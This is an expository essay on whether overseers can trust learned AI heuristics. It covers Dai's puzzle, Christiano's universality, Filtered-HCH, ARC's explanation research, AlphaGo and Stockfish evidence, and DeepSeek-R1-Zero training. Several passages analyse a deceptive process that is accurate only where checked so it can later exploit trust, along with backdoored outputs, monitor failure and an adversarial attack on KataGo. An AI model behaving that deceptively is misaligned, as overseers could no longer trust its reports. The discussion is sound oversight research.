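Dai's puzzle gives the solver a clue, t, and asks for a string of ones and zeros, s, that a fixed rule F accepts together with that clue. Suppose the strings have ten digits. In the first round, the overseer's copies try all 1,024 of them, and distillation trains a model to find the answers faster. The model learns that the first digit of the answer is almost always 1 if the clue contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise, so it can usually skip half of the strings.

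The next puzzle has eleven digits. The overseer splits it in the obvious way, asking one copy of the model for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. The shortcut only helps with the first digit, which the overseer has already fixed, so neither copy benefits from it. Each copy searches its own 1,024 possibilities, and together they try all 2,048 strings. If the overseer knew the shortcut, it could usually rule out half of them by looking at the clue. But the shortcut is stored in the model's parameters, and neither the overseer nor the model can describe it.

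Saunders proposed that the overseer ask the model how likely each branch is to contain a complete solution, then search the most promising branch first. A model that has learned the shortcut will give a high probability to the correct first digit, and the overseer can use this estimate without knowing how the model produced it. If the model picks the right branch 95% of the time and each branch takes 1,024 checks, the search takes about 1,075 checks on average, compared with 1,536 if the first branch is chosen at random. The worst case is still 2,048. AlphaGo Zero's value estimates guide its search in the same way.

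Dai objected that this works only for heuristics of a certain form, and that the overseer has to know the form in advance. A model might instead have learned an algorithm G that takes the clue and produces a list of complete guesses to try in order. G doesn't rate branches, so it isn't obvious how the overseer could benefit from it.

Saunders answered that amplification doesn't need to preserve every heuristic, as long as enough of them carry over to make each round's search deeper. He pointed out that the first AlphaGo's move-prediction network didn't learn everything expert players knew, but it learned enough to guide the search well. He thought a small set of general questions might capture part of the value of an algorithm like G.

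This seems right, and Saunders's own question may capture more of G than Dai's objection suggests. If G's first guess has a 60% chance of being correct, then every branch leading to that guess has at least a 60% chance of containing a solution. An overseer who always follows the highest number will reach G's guess one digit at a time. But the model must run G on the longer puzzle after training only on shorter ones. In 2018, Saunders acknowledged that simple reinforcement learning methods were bad at this kind of generalization. He concluded that, over some range of abilities, an unaligned system might directly solve a problem that an aligned one could not. He hoped more capable models would get past this range, but he wasn't sure his answers fully solved the problem.

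The question about branches is fairly safe in Dai's puzzle because F checks the final answer. A bad estimate wastes time, but it can't make a wrong string pass. This protection is weaker if several answers pass and some are worse than others. Suppose F tests computer programs and eight would pass, including one with a backdoor. The learned estimates determine which of the eight the search finds first. Saunders conceded that learning heuristics imperfectly might cause alignment problems unless researchers also find a way to make the search itself safe.

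### Learning to trust from a track record

Many judgements have no rule like F to check them, so the overseer needs some other reason to trust the model. The overseer can't ignore heuristics that nobody understands, because it would then know less than a program that uses them successfully and would not be ascription universal. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers how the overseer could learn what such a program knows.

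The overseer can judge a program's assumptions by their results. One of Christiano's examples is a program that reasons from assumptions such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Suppose the overseer gives this assumption a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If it is true, predictions based on it about whether Bob is lying should be right 90% of the time, and if it is false, only 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, 18 correct predictions out of 20 multiply the odds in its favor by about 1,570 and raise its probability to about 61%. Once the overseer accepts the assumption, it can follow the program's deductions and learn whatever the program has concluded.

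This is harder when the program doesn't reason in terms that people use. Christiano imagines a program that answers questions about a room with two people in it by simulating every atom. The simulation may contain a great deal of information about the people, but only as the positions of atoms. To use that information, the overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which links the program's internal quantities to facts that people recognize. The overseer can search for a hypothesis that explains many known facts at once. Christiano hopes that this search won't be much harder than finding the program, since a program that predicts human behavior well must already encode part of the link.

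His example of "alien reasoning" is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will go up today. It fills in a large table of numbers and uses the number in the top left corner as its forecast. Each row and its matching column stand for the same yes-or-no statement about the world, but the program has no labels identifying the statements. The number where a row and a column meet acts as the probability that both statements are true. The program only considers tables that obey certain rules of probability. For example, if one statement is known to be true, the probability that it and another statement are both true must equal the probability of the other statement alone. From the tables that obey the rules, the program chooses the one with the highest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries.

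A table with two statements shows how this can produce a forecast. One statement is known to be true, and the other, that the market will go up, has probability p. Under the rules, three of the table's entries are p and the fourth is 1, so its determinant is p − p². This is highest when p is 0.5, so the program forecasts a 50% chance, which is sensible for a program with no relevant information. With thousands of statements and many logical links between them, the forecasts could be very good, and people would have no idea why.

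The overseer can easily learn from the forecasts' track record that they are good. But that record covers only the top left corner of the table, and the rest may contain accurate beliefs about thousands of other things. A universal overseer has to work out what the rows mean and whether to believe the other entries. Christiano can give an argument for why this method should work, but he doesn't think the overseer can rely on finding that argument. It may be harder to find than the method, or too long to be practical, and he expects some good methods to have no clear argument in their favor.

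Christiano suggests that the overseer compare two explanations for the program's success. The first is that tables built this way just happen to give good forecasts. The second is that the world tends to be the way high-determinant tables describe it, once each row has its correct meaning. The second explains both why the forecasts are good and why the table obeys the rules of probability. If it is also simpler than explaining these two facts separately, the overseer should come to believe it, and with it the rest of the table. He calls this discussion speculative, and he had no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that would apply to such a case. The example makes it plausible that an overseer could learn from a method it doesn't understand, but it provides no estimate of how much work this would take.

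### Statements that are true only where someone can check

Christiano applied the same reasoning to Ramanujan. He thinks an overseer may use an intuition simply because it works, and has a further obligation only if the intuition also implies things that nobody can test against the track record that justified trusting it. Suppose a process P has suggested many theorems, all of which mathematicians have proved, and now suggests a formula that nobody can prove. The overseer can still reason that P's statements have always been true, so this one probably is too.

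Dai raised a problem with this inference. Let R be the hypothesis that P's statements are true, and R′ the hypothesis that they are true only in the cases that the overseer can check. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | record) / P(R′ | record) = [P(R) / P(R′)] × [P(record | R) / P(record | R′)]

Both hypotheses predict a perfect record, so the last fraction equals 1. A thousand more proofs would make other hypotheses less likely, but the overseer's choice between R and R′ would still depend entirely on how plausible each was at the start. Dai worried that R′ could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which would be unacceptable in a scheme that relies on many such judgements.

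Even a much smaller probability of R′ adds up over many processes. If R is 50 times as plausible as R′, R′ has a probability of about 2%. An overseer who relies on 20 independent processes then has about a 33% chance that at least one is unreliable where nobody can check. To keep this risk below 1% over 100 processes, the probability of R′ for each would have to be below about 1 in 10,000.

Christiano asked where Dai's 50% came from. He added that R′ is probably not catastrophic on its own, and becomes catastrophic only if P is working to push the whole system off course. This is a reasonable answer for an ordinary heuristic. A rule for recognizing huskies has no information about which photos people will check. It may fail on new photos, but its mistakes don't serve any purpose. Those mistakes could still make the system less capable, so the reply answers Dai's worry about safety better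 than it shows that amplification can keep up.

Christiano admitted that the inference fails if P has goals of its own. P might make true statements to earn the overseer's trust and exploit that trust later. The overseer can then no longer dismiss R′ as implausible, because a process with this plan has a reason to be accurate exactly where people can check. Its good record then supports the wrong conclusion, so the overseer has to find out what is happening inside P.

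Distillation could make this harder to find. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger argues that researchers should ascribe beliefs to a system partly by looking at the systems that helped create it. Suppose a process searches for ways to betray the overseer, and training then stores the results in a network, much like entries in a lookup table. Nobody would normally say a lookup table has a plan, so an overseer who examined only the finished network might miss the danger. The overseer would also need to understand the training that produced the network.

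Dai asked how much of a model the overseer has to understand. Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know the facts the model has learned, which can be much less than how the whole model works. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but the result probably contains no knowledge that the person running it lacks. An overseer could therefore use many learned tools with little extra effort. This answer is least helpful for models that are useful because they have learned a great deal that people don't know, and those are the most important ones here.

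### Filtered-HCH

Wentworth's worry about messages that spread through a huge tree whether or not they are true also applies to HCH. With 10¹⁰⁰ people, this selection might be far more powerful than the evolution that produced humans. Christiano proposed a version called Filtered-HCH, which uses HCH to check its own work:

1. HCH answers a question, and a filter receives the transcript, which contains every question, sub-question and answer.
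2. Filtered-HCH looks for the best argument that the transcript contains something harmful.
3. Filtered-HCH then judges whether, given this argument, the transcript should count as harmful.
4. The filter carries out the check three times and takes the majority verdict. If the verdict is "harmful", Filtered-HCH returns a warning symbol in place of the answer.

Every answer inside Filtered-HCH goes through the same filter. The people who check the transcript treat it as possibly hostile, even though the people who produced it trusted its contents.

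To see what the repetition could achieve, suppose that a computation with a budget of n has a small chance ε of turning malicious, whatever its input and whatever happened in earlier computations. Checking it takes a larger budget, kn, so each check has a chance of about kε of turning malicious. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three checks fail, which has a probability of

3(kε)²(1 − kε) + (kε)³ ≈ 3k²ε²

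The error is usually described as falling from ε to about k²ε², which leaves out the factor of 3. If ε is one in a million and k is 10, each check fails about once in 100,000 times, and the majority is wrong about three times in ten billion. But if k is 1,000, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, which is worse than having no filter. The filter helps only if k²ε is much smaller than 1, so the checks can't be too much larger than the work they check.

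The calculation also assumes that the three checks fail independently. This is doubtful, because similar people read the same transcript each time, and a passage that misleads one group may mislead the others. Suppose k is 10 and one in ten check failures has a cause that affects all three checks. The majority is then wrong about once in a million times, which is no better than the original ε. Some inputs might also make failure very likely, in which case no single small ε applies to all inputs. Christiano hoped that only a small part of the computation would be malicious in such a case, so that a small filter could detect it. Rohin Shah, who summarized the proposal, wrote that he didn't understand this part well.

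In one illustration of the filter, a team has proposed successful social policies for ten years and measures them with its own indicators. It then proposes turning everyone's skin blue because this policy gets the highest score ever. A human council approves the plan because the team has always been right, and the results are terrible. A filter that also drew on medical data and literature could have found objections not covered by the team's indicators. A reader asked how this was better than telling human overseers to be conservative about anything that might go wrong. The question is fair, since nobody has specified how the filter would find the right objection.

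Christiano's answer depends on universality. If a malicious process knows why its plan would work, then a universal filter knows this too and can reject the plan. Filtered-HCH therefore still needs an overseer that can find out what an opaque process knows, and people who can recognize a good objection. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that even researchers who are optimistic about monitoring and similar safeguards usually expect them to fail at some point, when people can't recognize malicious behavior even after someone points it out.

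### Explaining heuristics mathematically

More recent research tries to replace trust in a track record with an explanation of how a network works. Christiano now leads such a project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he founded. ARC wants to explain why a network behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train the network to improve the predicted behavior. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* says these explanations would be mathematical objects rather than descriptions in ordinary language, so people might use an explanation they could never read.

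In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC gives a rule that is almost the opposite of trusting a record, which is that ARC's methods should never assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. His example is estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 do, ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates 53%. Winer's method starts from a theoretical reason to expect 50% and treats each number as separate, so the 1,000 results affect only their own tiny share of the total, and the estimate is about 50.000003%.

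The method can be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. ARC thinks any such failure has a structural cause that researchers could find and add to the calculation. This would give the overseer a reason, independent of the checked cases, to expect good behavior in unchecked ones, which is what solving Dai's problem requires.

So far, ARC has mostly applied these methods to untrained networks. *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by random sampling. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than running it on random inputs, but this result holds on average over networks with random parameters. A trained network contains the structure that makes its heuristics work, and Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case in which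 such structure has to be found and used.

ARC also expects that researchers will have to watch a network during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, no method would be guaranteed to read its heuristics after training. Winer hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it. Knowing the training procedure is not enough. In AlphaZero's case, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine the network, but someone would have to repeat the training to get its heuristics from them, and even then the heuristics would not be in a readable form. Winer suggests adding a series of longer descriptions that take less time to run.

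Another of ARC's ideas, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag an answer that looks good but came from a different mechanism than the one that explains good answers in training. This could expose a process that gives true answers only when people can check them. Winer can't say how it would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

Interpretability, the broader study of what happens inside neural networks, faces similar difficulties. The review *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) notes that AI systems and people represent information differently, and that current methods for dividing a network into parts lack a solid theoretical basis. It can also be hard to tell whether a tool is reading a network's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues point out that many evaluations don't test whether researchers could have found the same behavior just by questioning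 the model. A tool may appear to detect something inside the model when it has only helped researchers get the model to reveal it.

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. This is more optimistic than his 2019 view that some good methods may have no clear argument behind them, although an explanation in ARC's sense doesn't have to be clear to a person. The second, riskier bet is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it by training, and he gives this less than an even chance. This second bet closely resembles the question of whether an overseer can keep up with a reinforcement learner. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

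In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi adds that some of what happens inside a network can't and shouldn't be explained, so a method also has to identify the parts that matter. ARC replied in 2026 that its current answers are clearer and easier to prove wrong, though not necessarily more comforting. Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

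## What game-playing systems found that people could not justify

Go and chess provide the best measurements of how far a system that learns from results can surpass human judgement, because every game has a definite result, programs can play millions of games, and ratings predict how often one player will beat another.

### Move 37

On March 10, 2016, AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 international titles. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Go tradition strongly discouraged this so early in a game, and according to Envisioning's *move 37*, professional commentators first assumed it was a mistake. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, as saying "no experienced human player would ever have played it". AlphaGo won the game,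 and the match by 4–1. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," Lee said, according to Google DeepMind.

This version of AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. About 325 points on the board were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have been about 30 times as likely to make that move.

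AlphaGo's tree search can overrule such an estimate. The exploration bonus for a move, as Silver and colleagues define it for AlphaGo Zero, is

U = c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability the network gives the move, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is how many times the search has tried any move from the position, and c is a constant. The first AlphaGo used almost the same rule. If the network gives an ordinary move a probability of 50%, the search has to try it 4,999 times before its bonus falls to that of an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search therefore rarely tries a move like 37 at first. But if the positions it leads to receive high evaluations, the search tries it more and more often.

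Such moves hardly ever occur in human games, so those evaluations had to come from another source. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value by playing against itself, and that another training run might never have explored such moves.

Fan Hui was also puzzled at first. After about ten seconds, he saw how the new stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. So an expert could make sense of the move soon after seeing it, though hardly any would have suggested it. Fan Hui had spent months advising the AlphaGo team and had good reason to take its moves seriously, whereas the commentators' first reaction was to reject this one. Move 37 is good evidence that learning from results produces ideas that people would not propose, but weaker evidence that people cannot evaluate those ideas when they have time and a reason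 to look closely.

### What AlphaGo Zero gained without human games

AlphaGo Zero provides more systematic evidence. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play and entered it in a tournament against earlier versions, with five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues report the results as Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

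| Player | How it learned | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

For comparison, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached a rating above 3,900, though ratings from separate groups of players are only roughly comparable.

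Without search, the network makes a single pass and plays the move it rates as most probable. It is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which beat a professional 5–0, so it should win more than a third of their games. Search adds another 2,130 points. People could carry out the bookkeeping of a tree search, since each step follows a simple rule. They would have much more trouble supplying the evaluations at the ends of the branches, which come from the network and which nobody can fully explain.

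Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted 60.4% of moves correctly in games it had not seen. It was stronger than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero early in training, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting both the moves and the winners of professional games, which led Silver and colleagues to suggest that AlphaGo Zero was learning a qualitatively different way to play.

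This result supports Silver and Sutton's claim that training on a fixed expert's opinion puts a ceiling on performance, but it doesn't test amplification. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate case, started from human games and used handwritten features, then improved by the same method as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 online but lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Human knowledge may have held Master back, but the two programs also differed in their inputs and in how they evaluated positions, so the match doesn't isolate the cause.

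AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. Later it found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually it dropped some of these for previously unknown variations. But it was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally, sometimes across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things people learn, because anyone can work through the forced moves in order. Some knowledge may therefore be easy to reach by explicit steps but hard to acquire as an intuition, as well as the reverse.

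### Handwritten and learned evaluation in chess

Chess allows a more direct comparison between rules that people can read and judgements that they can't. For years, the chess program Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had built from familiar chess concepts, and used a tree search over those evaluations to choose a move. Programs of this kind were already far stronger than any person because they could examine so many positions, so human-readable judgement combined with an enormous search can go well beyond human ability.

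In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions from basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand. They could run the old and new evaluations inside the same program, so the difference in strength shows roughly what the network contributed. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports two test matches:

- In 60,000 fast games, with ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. This is a gain of about 93 Elo.
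- In 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight processor threads, it gained about 89 Elo.

Either result means scoring about 63% of the available points. Stockfish gained about 80 Elo a year between 2016 and 2021, so the network initially improved the program by about as much as a year of ordinary progress. The program improved this much even though it typically examines only about half as many positions per second when it uses the network.

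Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo stronger than the previous one. Part of that gain came from other improvements.

The developers kept the handwritten evaluation unchanged for another three years. They thought it might lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but neither happened. By July 2023 they had deleted it. According to their note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, it was probably the best of its kind and made up about a quarter of the program's code, but removing it weakened the program by only about 2 Elo. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the project's documentation, says the old evaluation was by then about 250 Elo weaker than the network, a gap at which the weaker program scores about 19% of the points.

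The larger figure partly reflects three years in which only the network improved, so the gain of about 90 Elo is a fairer estimate of how much opaque evaluation added to the best handwritten rules of the time. The later gap still matters because it shows which approach had more room to improve.

Stockfish's developers first trained its network on evaluations of millions of positions from a moderate-depth search, rather than directly on wins and losses. If the search used the handwritten rules at first, as seems likely, the process closely resembled amplification. Combining human-readable rules with lookahead produced better evaluations than the rules alone, and distillation stored the result in a network. This supports Christiano's view that such a loop can produce better judgement than it starts with.

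The resemblance is weaker on safety, because nobody had to endorse what the network had learned, and the developers kept a new version if it won enough test games. Stockfish has also come to rely on a system that learned from results. Its developers have worked with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open version of AlphaZero. For the 2026 release, Stockfish 19, they used a Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 Elo over the previous release from this and several other changes.

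### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

An overseer who would reject a good move might accept it after training. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn ideas that AlphaZero had developed and that seemed to be missing from human games.

For every position, AlphaZero's network produces a long list of internal numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of numbers, v, of the same length. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rated as worse, and looked for a v that satisfied

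v · z(preferred) > v · z(worse)

at every step of the two lines. They also required v to have as few non-zero entries as possible, so that it would pick out one idea and not a mixture. If the search preferred a line because it gradually improved the position of the pieces, for example, v might measure that improvement.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. To check whether a concept was useful, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder by keeping only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

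The players first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied the lines AlphaZero had calculated for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
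|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which justifies the apparent waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. People can follow each step of this explanation, but Schut and colleagues had more trouble saying what this puzzle had in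 common with others illustrating the same concept.

The experiment makes it plausible that experts can absorb some of what a self-taught system has learned, even when nobody can put it into words, but it is a small proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. They also had no comparison group of players who studied other AlphaZero positions, although they made that comparison when they taught the early version of the program. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for people who routinely look for unusual ideas.

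The concepts had to be easy to teach to another network, which also limits what the result can show about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge. Other research suggests that the rest is partly familiar to people and partly not. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts represented in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

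### How professional Go changed

Go players have been learning from programs on a much larger scale. In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to rate each move by how much it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. They found that professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, which became more strongly associated with good play.

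*Computers and chess masters* reviews two related studies. In the first, Choi and colleagues found that move quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods came out. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. In the second, Shin and colleagues found that professionals serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

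Players can make better moves without understanding why the moves are good. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and keep using them. Copying helps most in the opening, where the same positions recur. In the middle of a game, players face positions that nobody has studied and have to judge for themselves.

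Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) also studied this part of the game in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. For each position, they built a network that links groups of stones and disputed areas by how strongly a change in one affects the others, and they used a single number to summarize how entangled the whole board is. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this number was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals now play positions almost as entangled as those of a strong program, but their error rates rise steadily as fights accumulate, while programs seem to keep theirs low.

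The increase started eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so the new programs can't explain all of it. Still, the studies are reasonably consistent in showing that people can learn within a few years from systems that found strategies by winning, but remain far behind those systems. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, said after losing to AlphaGo Master that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* records.

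### Knowing everything a Go program knows

In a 2021 post, Daniel Filan challenged researchers to learn everything that the best available Go program knows about Go. The best public program at the time was KataGo, which learned mainly from self-play. Researchers succeed only if the program they studied is still the best, or about as good as the best, when they finish.

Filan gave two tests of whether a person knows everything the program knows. The person could write a new program that played just like it, without copying its parameters. They could also predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who mirrors its moves, without trying this out in a game. Passing these tests takes much more than learning to play a few of the program's usual openings. One commenter pointed out that this standard is close to what Christiano's ascription universality requires of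 an overseer.

Several readers doubted that the goal was clear enough to pursue. Donald Hobson argued that the only way to find out what an algorithm will do is generally to run it, and a person can't run one as large as KataGo by hand. Two equally strong programs may also choose different moves because their training began from different random numbers, and nobody could derive such choices from the principles of Go. Filan replied that an approximate description of the program's play would be enough if it captured the relevant details, and that people could use programs they had written themselves as aids.

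Richard Ngo compared the task to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of statements, which he thought could be wildly unmanageable. Filan was willing to accept statements of the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y", but he agreed that the challenge would need a massive effort and said he would be surprised if it took less than ten person-years. Another reader, Nisan, proposed an easier version, in which a system could correctly explain any move or principle on request. Nisan's version seems more useful for oversight, because an overseer judging a particular move needs only the knowledge that bears on that move.

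### A weakness that ordinary play did not reveal

Filan's test about unfamiliar strategies was a good one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by normal standards.

The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker captures the whole ring. Giving KataGo more time to search helped but did not remove the weakness. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs, and a strong human player learned to use it against them without a computer's help.

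KataGo had played an enormous number of games without correcting this mistake, most likely because copies of the same program rarely build such rings against each other, so misjudging them almost never changed who won. Learning from results only corrects errors that affect the results. It can also expose the remaining errors when the opponent changes, since the attacking program also learned from wins and losses.

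Defences have only partly worked. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tried three: training the program on positions that people had constructed to show the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and switching to a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with further variations on the ring.

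The attack undermines the assumption that a strategy must be sound because it wins. Opponents had good reason to trust the programs' judgement of ordinary positions, but the programs' record in those positions was not evidence that they could judge rings. People could also explain the failure simply, because anyone who knows the rules can count the empty points next to a group of stones and see that it is running out of them. An overseer who broke the position down into explicit questions might have noticed a danger that the learned intuition missed. But the overseer would have had to ask about the right group, and before the attack nobody had a reason to.

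### What exact rules make possible

All these measurements depend on Go's exact rules, so the results are hard to apply to tasks such as designing a transit system, where no rule lets a program score every finished design. Even for Go, DeepMind had to choose the scoring rules carefully, because the systems people normally use don't always give a clear score if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply to any final position.

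AlphaGo Zero could also play millions of games without consequences outside the computer, whereas every trial of a new drug takes time and could do harm. Silver and colleagues say their method is most directly suited to games in which both players can see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Game results also don't establish how amplification compares with learning from outcomes, because the experiments set programs against individual people, who have limited time and no copies of themselves. Nobody has measured how well an overseer with thousands of AI assistants would play Go if none of them had learned from wins. Stockfish's old evaluation suggests that such a group could play far better than unaided experts by combining readable judgements with a large search, but would usually lose to a competitor with a learned evaluation and the same computing power.

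## What reasoning models learned from rewards on final answers

A program can score a mathematical answer or a piece of code almost as clearly as it can score a game of Go, so developers can also train language models on results. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, including worked solutions to mathematics problems. When rewards for right answers improve such a model, it may only be using human methods more reliably, or it may have found methods that people never gave it, which an overseer would have much more trouble with.

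### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an experimental model that DeepSeek trained before it finished R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they started from a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train a base model on solutions written by people before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to reason.

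Each training step used 32 questions. As described earlier, the model wrote 16 solutions to each, and a program turned their rewards for correctness and format into advantages. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training then adjusts the model to increase the average of

(π<sub>new</sub> / π<sub>old</sub>) · A − β · D

Here A is a solution's advantage, and π<sub>new</sub>/π<sub>old</sub> is how many times as likely the adjusted model is to write that solution as the model that produced it. The program caps this ratio so that no single solution can change the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a recent copy of itself. The weight on D, β, is only 0.001, so the model could move a long way over the 10,400 steps of training.

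An example with invented numbers shows how this can teach a model to check its work. Suppose the model checks its work in 4 of the 16 solutions and gets 3 of those right. It also gets 3 of the 12 unchecked solutions right. The average reward is 6/16, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has about −0.77. The advantages add up to about +3.1 for the checked solutions and about −3.1 for the unchecked ones. If a single parameter, the log-odds of checking, controlled whether the model checks its work, one update with a step size of 1 would raise the probability of checking from 25% to about 29%.

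In this example, the model checks its solutions more often because checked solutions were right more often, even though nobody rewarded checking itself. Training also favors any other habit that tends to accompany right answers, whether or not an overseer would approve of it.

### What improved

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored about 38%. Newer models score much higher, but these results still show how much a base model can gain from a reward that contains no information about individual steps.

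DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with its test questions but concedes that paraphrases may remain. The finished R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME questions, which were published after its training, so leaked answers can't explain most of its ability.

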